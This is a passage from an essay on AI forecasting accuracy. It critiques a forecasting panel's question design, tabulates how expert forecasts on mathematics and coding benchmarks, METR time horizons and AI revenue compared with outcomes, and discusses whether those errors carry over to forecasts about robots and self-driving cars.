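0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

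which is much higher than the panelist's own 23%.

Asking panelists to predict what percentage of the panel will choose an answer adds a further problem. In a simplified version of titotal's example, a panelist expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The institute scores by squared error, so the best answer is the average of those outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely outcome. Few panelists seem likely to have worked this out after reading a three-and-a-half-page question, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it.

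The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a definite result to score forecasts against. The design also separates an expert's own opinion from their prediction of everyone else's. Even if Bob always says that progress is rapid, he can earn a good score by accurately predicting what his colleagues will say.

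That justifies asking about the panel, but not leaving out the direct question. A panelist who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may be unsure about AI, or sure about AI but have a low opinion of the panel. titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability, then for the probability that each scenario gets the most votes. Researchers could score the second answer and use the first to learn what experts believe.

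Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who thinks even the "slow" scenario is too fast has nothing slower to choose, and the scenario's description may also have made rapid progress seem more normal.

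The scenarios are even less useful for comparing modalities because each combines several kinds of progress. By 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in software and the slow one in housework. Panelists would then have to decide which counts for more, and their vote would not show the difference between language models and robots.

### How forecasts about language models turned out

Recent forecasts about language models have mostly been too low. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute with a review by Todd, a member of the LEAP panel (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

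| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | Apparently September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
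| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (typical forecast) | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, was the furthest off. Less than two years later, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Only 23% of LEAP's experts had expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, but it had nearly done so by September 2026, with a score of 94%.

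The result for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had collectively solved three. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which may refer to a different set of problems. Both scores are far above the forecast of 14%.

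The forecast for METR's time horizon also seems to have been too low. The best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

No directly comparable figures exist for the newest models, but the available estimates are well above 3.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. If that refers to a 50% success rate, METR's usual relationship between task length and success implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours. Naam's estimate from index scores was 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. AI may therefore already have reached the eight-hour milestone too, which the median expert had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster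 in 2028.

The experts' forecast shows where they went wrong. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days means a doubling time of

255 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 216 days

or about seven months. That is close to METR's estimate of 196 days for all models since 2019. METR's estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, and at that rate the horizon would have reached about 11 hours by the end of the year. The experts had forecast a return to the older, slower trend.

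Todd describes making the same mistake in early 2025, when it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated percentage scores as if they grew in a straight line. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line puts it at 10% 18 months later, while continued doubling puts it at 32%.

Leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, but not by much on average. Todd thinks that when they promised a development within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. Some errors were larger. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

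AI has probably reached two of the milestones that the AI Impacts respondents expected by 2028. A model that can finish work that would take a programmer a week should be able to build a payment processing site, and coding agents already do machine learning work such as fine-tuning. The song milestone is harder to judge. Many people might mistake a generated song for a real one, but a fair test would need listeners who know the musician well.

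### Whether errors differ between language and other fields

The cleanest comparison between fields comes from a contest organized by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores a year later on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, video recognition and resistance to images altered to fool a model. Progress was much faster than they expected in mathematics, faster in general knowledge, slightly faster in video recognition, and slower in image robustness.

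These are only four benchmarks over one year, but the same people made the forecasts at the same time, so general optimism or pessimism can't explain the pattern. Later forecasts repeated the largest errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts).

Forecasts about robots are harder to judge because many of the deadlines are years away. *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, from an investor's annual report called State of AI, concluded that the report's forecast for humanoid robots had been right about the product but wrong about investment. Investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, but customers had not yet shown that they would keep using the robots after a trial. Using investment to predict useful robots would therefore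 have produced forecasts that were too optimistic.

People also seem to predict technical progress better than its effects on society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions from 2021. Its technical predictions were mostly right, including those about chatbots and agents. It also predicted that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Its political and cultural predictions were mostly wrong. However, forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by 2026.

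Forecasters have underestimated AI most in mathematics and programming, where models can practice on problems that a computer can check. They were closer on video recognition and on how much people would use AI at work, and they overestimated image robustness. The same acceleration in language models caused many of the recent errors, so those errors are not separate pieces of evidence that the next forecast will also be too low.

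It would therefore be a mistake to move every robot forecast earlier because AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than researchers predicted. Better language models can help control a robot or a car, but they don't remove the need to get a taxi service approved in a new city or to build a gear factory. LEAP's forecasts for self-driving cars will be a good test of how much those obstacles matter, because experts forecast 20% of trips in 2030 and superforecasters forecast 8%, though the two groups had similar views on most questions.
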